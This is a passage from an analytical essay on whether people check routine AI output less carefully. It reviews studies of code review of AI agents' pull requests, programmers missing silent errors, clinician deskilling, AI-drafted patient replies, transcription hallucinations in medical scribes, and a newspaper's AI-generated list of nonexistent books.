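Comparing how reviewers treat dull, minor changes with how they treat others comes closest to testing the level claim. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compared acceptance and discussion by type of change. Documentation and routine maintenance stand in for tedious, low-stakes work here, since nobody asked the reviewers how dull they found each change. Changes to tests are closer to tedious but important work, because a faulty test can let later errors through.

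The table covers the three agents with the most pull requests. "Comments" means the average number of review comments by people per pull request.

| | Copilot: merged | Devin: merged | Codex: merged | Copilot: comments | Devin: comments | Codex: comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | 61% | 71% | 92% | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| **Routine maintenance** | 44% | 57% | 84% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
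| **Tests** | 37% | 50% | 84% | 1.50 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| **New features** | 38% | 54% | 81% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| **Bug fixes** | 42% | 43% | 82% | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Maintainers merged documentation more often than new features for all five agents, by between 11 and 23 percentage points, which fits the claim that reviewers check dull changes less. The results for tests don't fit it. If tedium made reviewers approve changes with little checking, they should accept tests about as readily as documentation, but for three of the agents the acceptance rate for tests was within four points of the rate for features.

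The comments fit the claim even less well. People commented more on documentation than on features when Copilot or Devin wrote the change, but less when one of the other three agents did. If the claim were right, routine maintenance would draw fewer comments than bug fixes, but it drew more for every agent except Copilot. These averages rest on a small minority of pull requests, because 90.6% had no review comments. For Codex the figure was 98.2%, so its pull requests provide almost no evidence about differences between types of change, although they make up about two thirds of the total.

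Even the high acceptance of documentation changes may have nothing to do with careless review. Easy changes contain fewer errors, and maintainers can reject a well-written feature because they don't want it, but are less likely to reject a corrected paragraph for that reason. Suppose reviewers rejected Devin's changes only for errors. If they were equally careful with both types and caught 80% of the faulty changes in each, the acceptance rates would imply that 36% of the documentation changes and 58% of the features were faulty. The same rates would result if 58% of both were faulty and reviewers caught 80% of the faulty features but only 50% of the faulty documentation changes.

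The types are also only a rough guide to stakes. Correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment and changing the installation instructions both count as documentation, but wrong instructions could waste the time of every new user. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) reports that developers accepted an average of 86.8% of the lines agents edited in documentation-related pull requests, and often made few later corrections. Without a comparable figure for other code, this doesn't show that documentation gets less checking.

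Decisions can be fast even when the work isn't dull. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to fix performance problems, which can require careful reasoning about how a program behaves. The median time to a decision was about 1.2 hours for accepted fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. Some of the slow rejections were automatic closures after inactivity, so the gap doesn't measure how long people spent deciding. Nearly half of the accepted fixes were merged in less than an hour, so it is hard to read a quick merge as a sign of boredom.

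### Which changes reviewers say they would accept

Reviewers' own accounts distinguish more clearly between types of change. Two papers from October 2026 report different parts of one survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

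| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk cleanup** | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| **Documentation** | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| **Added tests** | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| **Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does)** | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| **Performance** | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| **Concurrency (tasks that run at the same time)** | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| **Complex new features** | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| **Login and security code** | 8.4% | 5.4% |

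Respondents would accept routine changes on much easier terms than complex or sensitive ones, which supports the level claim better than anything in the AIDev records. But they made the same distinction for human-written changes and were relaxed about a colleague's documentation, for example, so wanting to offload work to an AI can't be the main explanation.

Refactoring helps separate the effects of tedium and stakes because it can be both very dull to review and risky. One respondent described broad AI-written refactors as "mechanical but spread across many files", and a small slip can change a program's behaviour without failing a test. If tedium mattered most, respondents should accept refactoring about as readily as cleanup, but only 19.7% would accept it when an AI wrote it. This suggests that perceived risk matters more than tedium, as view three predicts, although the survey didn't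 ask how tedious each type of change was.

Respondents were also less willing to accept routine work without an explanation when AI had written it. Willingness fell by 18 points for both documentation and tests. It fell much less for security code, mainly because so few would accept even a colleague's without an explanation. The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. Respondents who would accept a change without an explanation might still read it.

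### Approval as reviewers gain experience

The claim that checking declines needs evidence that follows the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to study 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes. They ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience with agent changes and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for revisions fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict.

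Those figures compare the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Yu and colleagues take the combination as a sign of habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. They argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely.

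But comments could fall even if reviewers inspected code as carefully as before. Suppose approving reviews contained no line comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals alone would reduce the average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline. If approving reviews averaged 0.3 comments, the rise in approvals would still explain about two thirds of it. Better code, rather than less careful reading, could also explain their finding that comments fell mainly among reviewers whose approval rates rose.

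The main alternative to habituation is that reviewers approved more changes because the agents had earned their trust. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the code improved. They did find that the typical size of a change stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approvals. But the code could have become more accurate without becoming shorter.

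Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers evidently hadn't become more lenient about everything. They could have grown used to agents in particular, but improvements in the agents could also explain the difference.

The best evidence against the idea that agents earned more trust by improving is that approval was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. If better agents were the cause, new reviewers should also have become more approving as the year went on. But the effects of experience and time are hard to separate, because every reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer.

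Experience could also improve the code itself. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign Copilot a reported bug or requested feature. With practice, they may choose more suitable tasks and describe them better. Approval would then rise with the reviewer's experience even if checking stayed the same. Approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points, while the changes for the other three agents Yu and colleagues compared were small enough to be due to chance.

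Delays are harder to explain by reflexive approval. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in a queue but got less attention once a reviewer reached them. They couldn't measure reading time, so the drop in attention is a guess, but the queue fits view four.

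The study doesn't test whether checking falls faster on dull work, because it combines all types of change. AIDev labels the types, so researchers could compare approval trends for documentation and features. A steeper rise for documentation would be some evidence that checking falls faster there, though researchers would still need to know whether agents had improved more at documentation.

### Trends in AI research projects

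More recently, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared reviews from January to March 2024, before agents were in common use, with reviews from October 2025 to June 2026. The reviews came from 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects.

The share of changes that another person reviewed hardly moved, staying at roughly 80% for changes without detected AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears if projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests. A few busy projects therefore seem to account for much of the gap.

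Reviewers' comments fell much more, from 3.96 per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026 on changes without detected AI use and 1.44 on AI-assisted ones. The rate fell partly because changes got longer. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. AI-assisted changes averaged almost the same number, 1.11.

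Longer changes could still mean weaker checking. If errors increase with the number of lines and reviewers make fewer comments, they may miss more errors. But AI reviewers may have taken over some of the commenting, and the human-written group isn't a clean comparison because it includes AI use that left no trace.

The lowest review rates were for the 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so most of the fall came from a change in the mix of projects. Work in such volume may well be repetitive, so this part of the data seems closest to the claim that checking is thinnest on dull, minor changes. However, Bodkin and colleagues didn't classify what the accounts submitted, so the changes could have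 been trivial updates or substantial research code.

### Errors that get through

If reviewers miss more errors in agents' changes, more of those changes should need fixing later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that repaired a specific fault in an earlier change within 30 days, and used human annotators and a language model to confirm the matches. They found such a fix for 4.5% of agents' merged changes. In a period when they could compare agents with people, they found one for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's.

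This makes it less likely that reviewers had become more approving because agents' code was better than people's. It doesn't show that reviewers checked agents' code less. If agents made more errors to begin with, more would get through even if reviewers caught the same share. It also doesn't rule out that agents had earned reviewers' trust, because they could have improved a lot during 2025 and still have been worse than people on average.

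The link between light review and later fixes is also unclear. Across all projects, agents' changes that later needed a fix had slightly less review time and slightly fewer comments and other review activity. Within a single project, more review activity went with higher odds of a fix, and review time was not significantly related to later fixes. The likely reason is that complicated changes attract more discussion and are also more likely to go wrong, so a simple comparison can make careful review look harmful.

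Follow-up fixes are a particularly poor measure of errors in dull work because they include only errors that someone noticed and considered worth repairing. A wrong sentence in documentation that nobody reads won't be fixed, and a test that passes when it shouldn't will stay that way until the fault it was meant to catch appears. A low fix rate for minor changes could mean that they contain few errors or that nobody looks at them after the merge either.

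### What reviewers say and what they do

In an October 2026 survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues found that 61.1% of reviewers want stronger evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one, while 11.3% want less. If they ran out of time to verify an uncertain part of a change, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. One reviewer contradicted the claim that people check dull work less, saying they had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" and now gave them maximum scrutiny because AI-written tests often miss important cases.

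The records suggest that people review AI code less strictly than they said in the survey. They took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as human ones, but wrote fewer evaluative comments on them and, by mid-2025, approved them more readily. The simplest explanation is that people overstate how carefully they check. In the laboratory study of silent errors, most programmers who missed an error were still confident in the result. The survey may also have attracted people with strong views about AI code, since it yielded 239 usable responses after the researchers collected nearly 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn.

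Both accounts could also be true, because reviewers say they check AI code differently as well as more strictly. When respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time each took, running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes and writing feedback ranked lower. A reviewer who runs a program on their own computer and then approves the change may leave no comment. If many reviewers work this way, AIDev would show less discussion of AI code even where people checked it more.

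The survey and the records may also describe different situations. Respondents were probably thinking of AI-written changes from other people, including strangers, and 60.7% considered low-effort submissions from newcomers a problem. Many of the changes in AIDev may come from developers using an agent on their own projects. Someone can be suspicious of a stranger's AI-written code and still merge their own agent's work within minutes.

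Timing may account for some of the difference. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones, consistent with the distrust in the survey, but by June they approved agents' changes more often. If familiarity had reduced that distrust, survey respondents who had reviewed the most AI-written changes should have trusted them more. They did, but the association was weak and barely distinguishable from chance.

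## Can people return to careful checking when it matters?

Checking minor work lightly is safe only if people notice when an output needs a closer look and can still give it one. View three depends on both, and the other views give reasons to doubt them. People who skip checks to avoid dull work may never open the summary that contains a contract deadline. People whose attention drifts may not notice that it has. If people check mainly because they might have to answer for mistakes, they will look harder only when they expect questions and have the time.

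The invented figures from view three show how much selective checking depends on noticing which summary matters. Suppose an error would lose 20 minutes in 49 of the year's 50 summaries, but 6,000 minutes in the other one. As before, one summary in ten has an error, and a five-minute check finds 70% of errors. Checking only the important summary saves 415 minutes a year on average, after subtracting the time spent checking, while checking all 50 saves about 239. Selective checking therefore saves more than checking everything only if the person recognises the important summary more than about 57% of the time.

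### What users say about checking less

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without much evaluation. The users said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use AI output directly for high-value work, and another checked less when rushing, even if the result was worse. View three recommends most of this, but checking less because a task is uninteresting is closer to view one.

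Some users knowingly skipped checks. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, which suggests they believed they should check, rather than that they had decided it wasn't worth the time. Others didn't notice they had stopped checking. One said that when they were really busy they "might not even realize" they had stopped evaluating the output, and another noticed only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

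View three can account for the deliberate lapses but not the unnoticed ones, and interviews can't tell us how common the unnoticed kind is.

### Programmers and silent errors

In the programming experiment that followed, each of the 36 participants used the coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent error and one with an error that made the automated tests fail. The failed tests came with a comment explaining what was wrong. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could hand it in, but the instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

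One task was to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would still owe $40. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose the error. Participants had to read the code closely or try a charge with an equal refund. Nine of the 12 people given this task fixed the error, the best result for any task. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged overlapping class times but also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one person in 12 fixed it. Average confidence on that task was still 4.08 out of 5.

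Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the 28 tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the 43 where they missed it, though they spent some of the extra time making the repair. The table shows how far they got with the silent errors in each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests** | 92% | 91% |
| **Checked a risk specific to the task** | 50% | 63% |
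| **Produced evidence that exposed the error** | 42% | 57% |
| **Recognised the error** | 31% | 54% |
| **Fixed the error** | 28% | 51% |

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do an extra check afterwards, but they aimed their checks better and more often understood what the results meant. One participant, having failed a task they thought they had passed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. This is encouraging evidence that people can return to closer checking once they learn they have missed something. But everyone received the feedback, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. Nearly half of the silent errors still got through in the second round.

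Visible failures seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct output came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to make people relax again. That is possible, but the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The drop also seems too large. If the benefit had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the share of silent errors participants fixed before that round's visible failure, rather than falling to 9%.

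The experiment didn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether people check more carefully when more depends on the result. One participant said they would have made more effort on a serious task, but "these tasks felt low stakes". With higher stakes, a beginner might look for longer but still not know where to look. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent errors, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

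### Interrupting an agent at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture of experienced users. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported less favourably that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

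A higher interruption rate doesn't show that users interrupted at the right moments. Suppose ten turns in every hundred go wrong. A user who interrupts nine turns might stop nine of those ten, or might stop nine that were going well and miss every mistake. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know which turns needed an interruption, and Anthropic didn't measure that.

Many interruptions seem to have had little to do with catching errors. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

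Something other than experience may have changed users' behaviour. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default until users change the setting. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February required an average of about five a day, so users who did so may have differed from most newcomers from the start.

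Data from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models gives little sign that people save their attention for difficult work. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. Complex tasks also aren't always important, and less involvement can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

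### Whether people keep the skill to check

Knowing that an output matters doesn't help someone who can no longer judge it. Lee and colleagues warn that people who leave routine work to AI lose the practice that prepares them for exceptions.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations before and after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

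Unaided detection fell at these clinics after they introduced AI, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison clinics without AI, and other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the workload and the mix of patients may have changed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The fall was largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

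The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations where they used it, also below the 28.4% they had achieved without help a few months earlier. Since randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, a change in patients or conditions may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors working without it had already become worse through using it on other days.

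Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think reliance on AI may have made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't tell reduced effort from lost skill. The difference matters because people can try harder as soon as they see a reason to, but a lost skill takes time to rebuild.

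A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the Norwegian trial's margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats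 the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence from other work. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers', but the juniors showed no average gain on a later task without AI. Customer-support agents, however, kept some of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was unavailable.

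People can also quickly become less persistent. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on short arithmetic and reading tasks with an AI assistant for about ten minutes before losing access to it. They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The decline occurred mainly among those who said they had used the AI to get answers directly, who made up 61% of the AI users in one experiment. People are unlikely to have forgotten arithmetic in ten minutes, so a change in motivation is a more likely explanation, and Riva and colleagues mention it as one possibility. None of these people were checking AI output, but a check that involves redoing the work takes the same kind of persistence, and people who have just been getting answers from an AI may have less of it.

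### When a better checker leaves people less prepared

Skill can also decline because maintaining it no longer seems worth the expense. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker that occasionally stops working. Staff lose skill without practice, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. In the authors' example, sensitivity (d′) depends on both the staff and the checker:

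d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is what people contribute without special training, K is what the staff's skill adds, and G is what the automated checker adds. When the checker stops working, G falls to zero. If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound items, the share of errors they catch is

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ reverses z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion. When G is large, staff and checker together already catch nearly every error, so extra skill adds little and the organisation pays for less of it. The table shows simulated results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

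| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest (G = 2.25)** | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| **Middle (G = 6.25)** | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| **Best (G = 16)** | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the last row, staff skill has fallen to 0.48. With the checker, d′ is about 4.1 and almost no errors get through, but d′ drops to about 0.85 when the checker is removed, and staff then miss nearly four errors in five.

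The organisation in this example bears the full cost of errors and knows that its staff will lose skill, so it isn't being careless. It misses an average of 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, counting periods with and without a working checker. Its total costs are also lower with the best checker. The reasoning behind view three can therefore be right on average and still leave people badly prepared to check alone.

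Staff also can't regain lost skill at once. Suppose they lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay good enough in the meantime, they must start with about 37% more skill than they need. They can respond more quickly by objecting more readily. If staff with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first failed.

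The figures are only illustrative, and the model suits specialist work better than meeting minutes. A manager who has skipped 40 summaries can still read the 41st, though they may have lost track of what the project team agreed. Gan and Gan treat losing track as a separate problem and leave it out of the model. To find out whether AI causes skills to decline, they propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone's skills without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to show whether practice prevents the decline.

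### Whether habits spread to important work

Even people who keep their skills might get used to approving minor output without checking it, and then treat important output the same way. None of the studies above tests this directly. A researcher could test it by having some people approve minor output unchecked while others check it carefully, then giving everyone the same important document with a planted error.

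The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after handling at least 50 requests. Approving routine requests may have made them less likely to stop at a dangerous one. But tiredness could produce the same decline, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve requests from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

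Other evidence suggests that the habit of skipping checks doesn't spread to everything. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request but still reject many of the agent's plans, so clicking through one kind of request evidently doesn't stop them from objecting to another. The rising approval rates among code reviewers don't settle whether the habit spreads, because Yu and colleagues combined minor and important changes. I wouldn't treat this as a general rule, but my best guess is that the habit spreads most easily when an important item looks just like the minor ones around it, as a contract deadline does in a set of weekly minutes.

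Even people who check more carefully when the stakes are high can be affected by settings they chose for routine work. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let it run any or practically any command without asking. A user who sets such a rule to avoid routine requests will not see the request for a dangerous command either, however carefully they would have read it.

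## Do small errors in routine text stay small?

View three's cost-benefit rule depends on an estimate of the loss if an error goes through, which people usually judge by the document in front of them. If a mistake in a dull document can later turn up in a medical record or a court order, their estimate will be too low and they will check too little. Five cases show how far such errors have spread, although some did very little harm.

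### Draft replies to patients

Many American health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals. The doctor who presses "send" is usually the last person who can catch a mistake. Answering these messages is a chore, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a 157% increase in their volume during the pandemic that has persisted.

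In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 20 primary care doctors edited 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

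At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PC Med Project, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least one in five must have edited it without fixing the error. Counting edits would therefore overstate how carefully those doctors checked.

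Doctors caught the most dangerous error no more often than the others, and only five recognized the child's ketoacidosis. This is a problem for the idea that people can save their attention for important work. A doctor who knew that a message was about ketoacidosis would surely read the reply closely, but here the draft made the message look minor.

The patients were fictional, so the errors harmed no one. In real clinics, doctors ignore many of the drafts. The systematic review includes three deployments where doctors initially used between 12% and 20% of drafts. In one of these, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. But doctors who adopt a draft may keep most of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft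 kept about 86% of it.

In a simulation with cancer patients' messages, also covered by the review, about 7% of drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unchanged. As a rough estimate, if doctors used a fifth of 1,000 such drafts and caught a third of the errors in them, about nine dangerous replies would reach patients. If they used 58%, about 27 would. Both estimates are probably too high, because doctors are more likely to discard a badly wrong draft and AI models have improved since these studies. Even so, doctors' decisions not to use drafts can prevent more errors than their checking does.

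### Clinical transcripts and notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. Some scribes use a separate model to turn speech into text, and that model can insert words nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, on 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds each. The clips came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

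The researchers ran each clip through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. They looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said, then confirmed the invented text by hand. This method works because the invented text usually changed from one run to the next, but it misses any that came out the same both times.

Invented text appeared in 187 clips, or 1.4%. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the two transcripts each added a different recipe. Of the affected transcripts, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a relative who didn't exist. The rate of invented text was higher for people with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), probably because long pauses tend to trigger it.

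An error rate of about 1% per clip can affect a large share of consultations, because a consultation is much longer than a clip. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,300 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained invented text. A ten-minute conversation is as long as 60 clips. If each clip-length stretch carried that risk independently, about half of such conversations would include at least one invented passage. The rate may differ for continuous recordings, though, and Whisper soon improved. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text.

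*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a version of Whisper called large-v3 still wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe built on Whisper, according to Fortune (2024). Its maker, Nabla, had adapted the model to medical language. But the tool deleted the audio for privacy, as Tom's Hardware reported, so even a patient doctor could check the notes only against memory. Nobody had recorded a complaint against a medical provider over invented text in these notes, which could mean that the errors did little harm or that nobody could prove where a mistake came from.

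Newer scribes still make serious mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were recorded or scripted, so no real patient was at risk. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, and the note still described an examination of the rash.

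The headline figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and the share of notes with one ranged from 28% to 97%. An AI model proposed the errors, and then it and a second model tried to refute them. In a sample, the reviewing model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The strict findings look sound, since a doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Some of the failures might disappear in a real clinic, where software often fills in the patient's name and the date.

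Doctors using a scribe in practice found fewer problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians in a pilot rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and made-up content in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, although the doctor had not proposed it. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the two-month pilot contained an error that serious. The true number could be higher, because doctors can report only the errors they notice.

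How often do clinicians correct these errors? No study here followed each error from the draft to the signed note, so the evidence is indirect:

- **What they change.** *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 713 edits by 73 clinicians. Tests and other orders featured in 40.0% of them, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while language style featured in only 7.2%. Clinicians clearly do correct facts. But the researchers sampled only notes that someone had edited, so the results can't show how often clinicians leave errors alone.
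- **Where they change it.** Clinicians edit the patient's history and the treatment plan most, and the examination and test results least, according to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026). These sections are short and structured, so they may need less editing. But the examination section is also where Fox and colleagues found invented findings.
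- **Whether it helps.** In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors often edited notes by an experimental AI system, but independent raters saw no significant improvement in the quality of care. The researchers doubt that the usual rating scales work well for AI-written notes.
- **What they miss.** *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Doctors checking a note from memory would probably find fewer.

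Clinicians' own accounts are more reassuring, though not entirely. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 regular AI users at a Romanian hospital, most of them using ChatGPT, said they checked an average of 70.3% of AI-generated documents line by line. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more checked less. By their own estimate, these clinicians don't fully check about three documents in ten. Most of the documents are discharge summaries and letters to other doctors, who will rely on them.

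Thorough review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Similar results depend largely on whether clinicians have enough time and a record of what the patient said.

### A newspaper's summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. PEN America reported that ten of the books didn't exist, although the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same supplement.

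The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia had used AI to produce the list. He told 404 Media that he normally checked such material but hadn't this time. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he says in its article *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. His client was King Features, a part of the publisher Hearst that sells ready-made content to newspapers, and it said he hadn't disclosed his use of AI. The *Sun-Times* then licensed the supplement, and nobody at the newspaper's parent company reviewed it. A spokesman for the parent company said it didn't usually review such inserts because they came from a newspaper publisher, according to a later 404 Media story quoted in Willison (2025).

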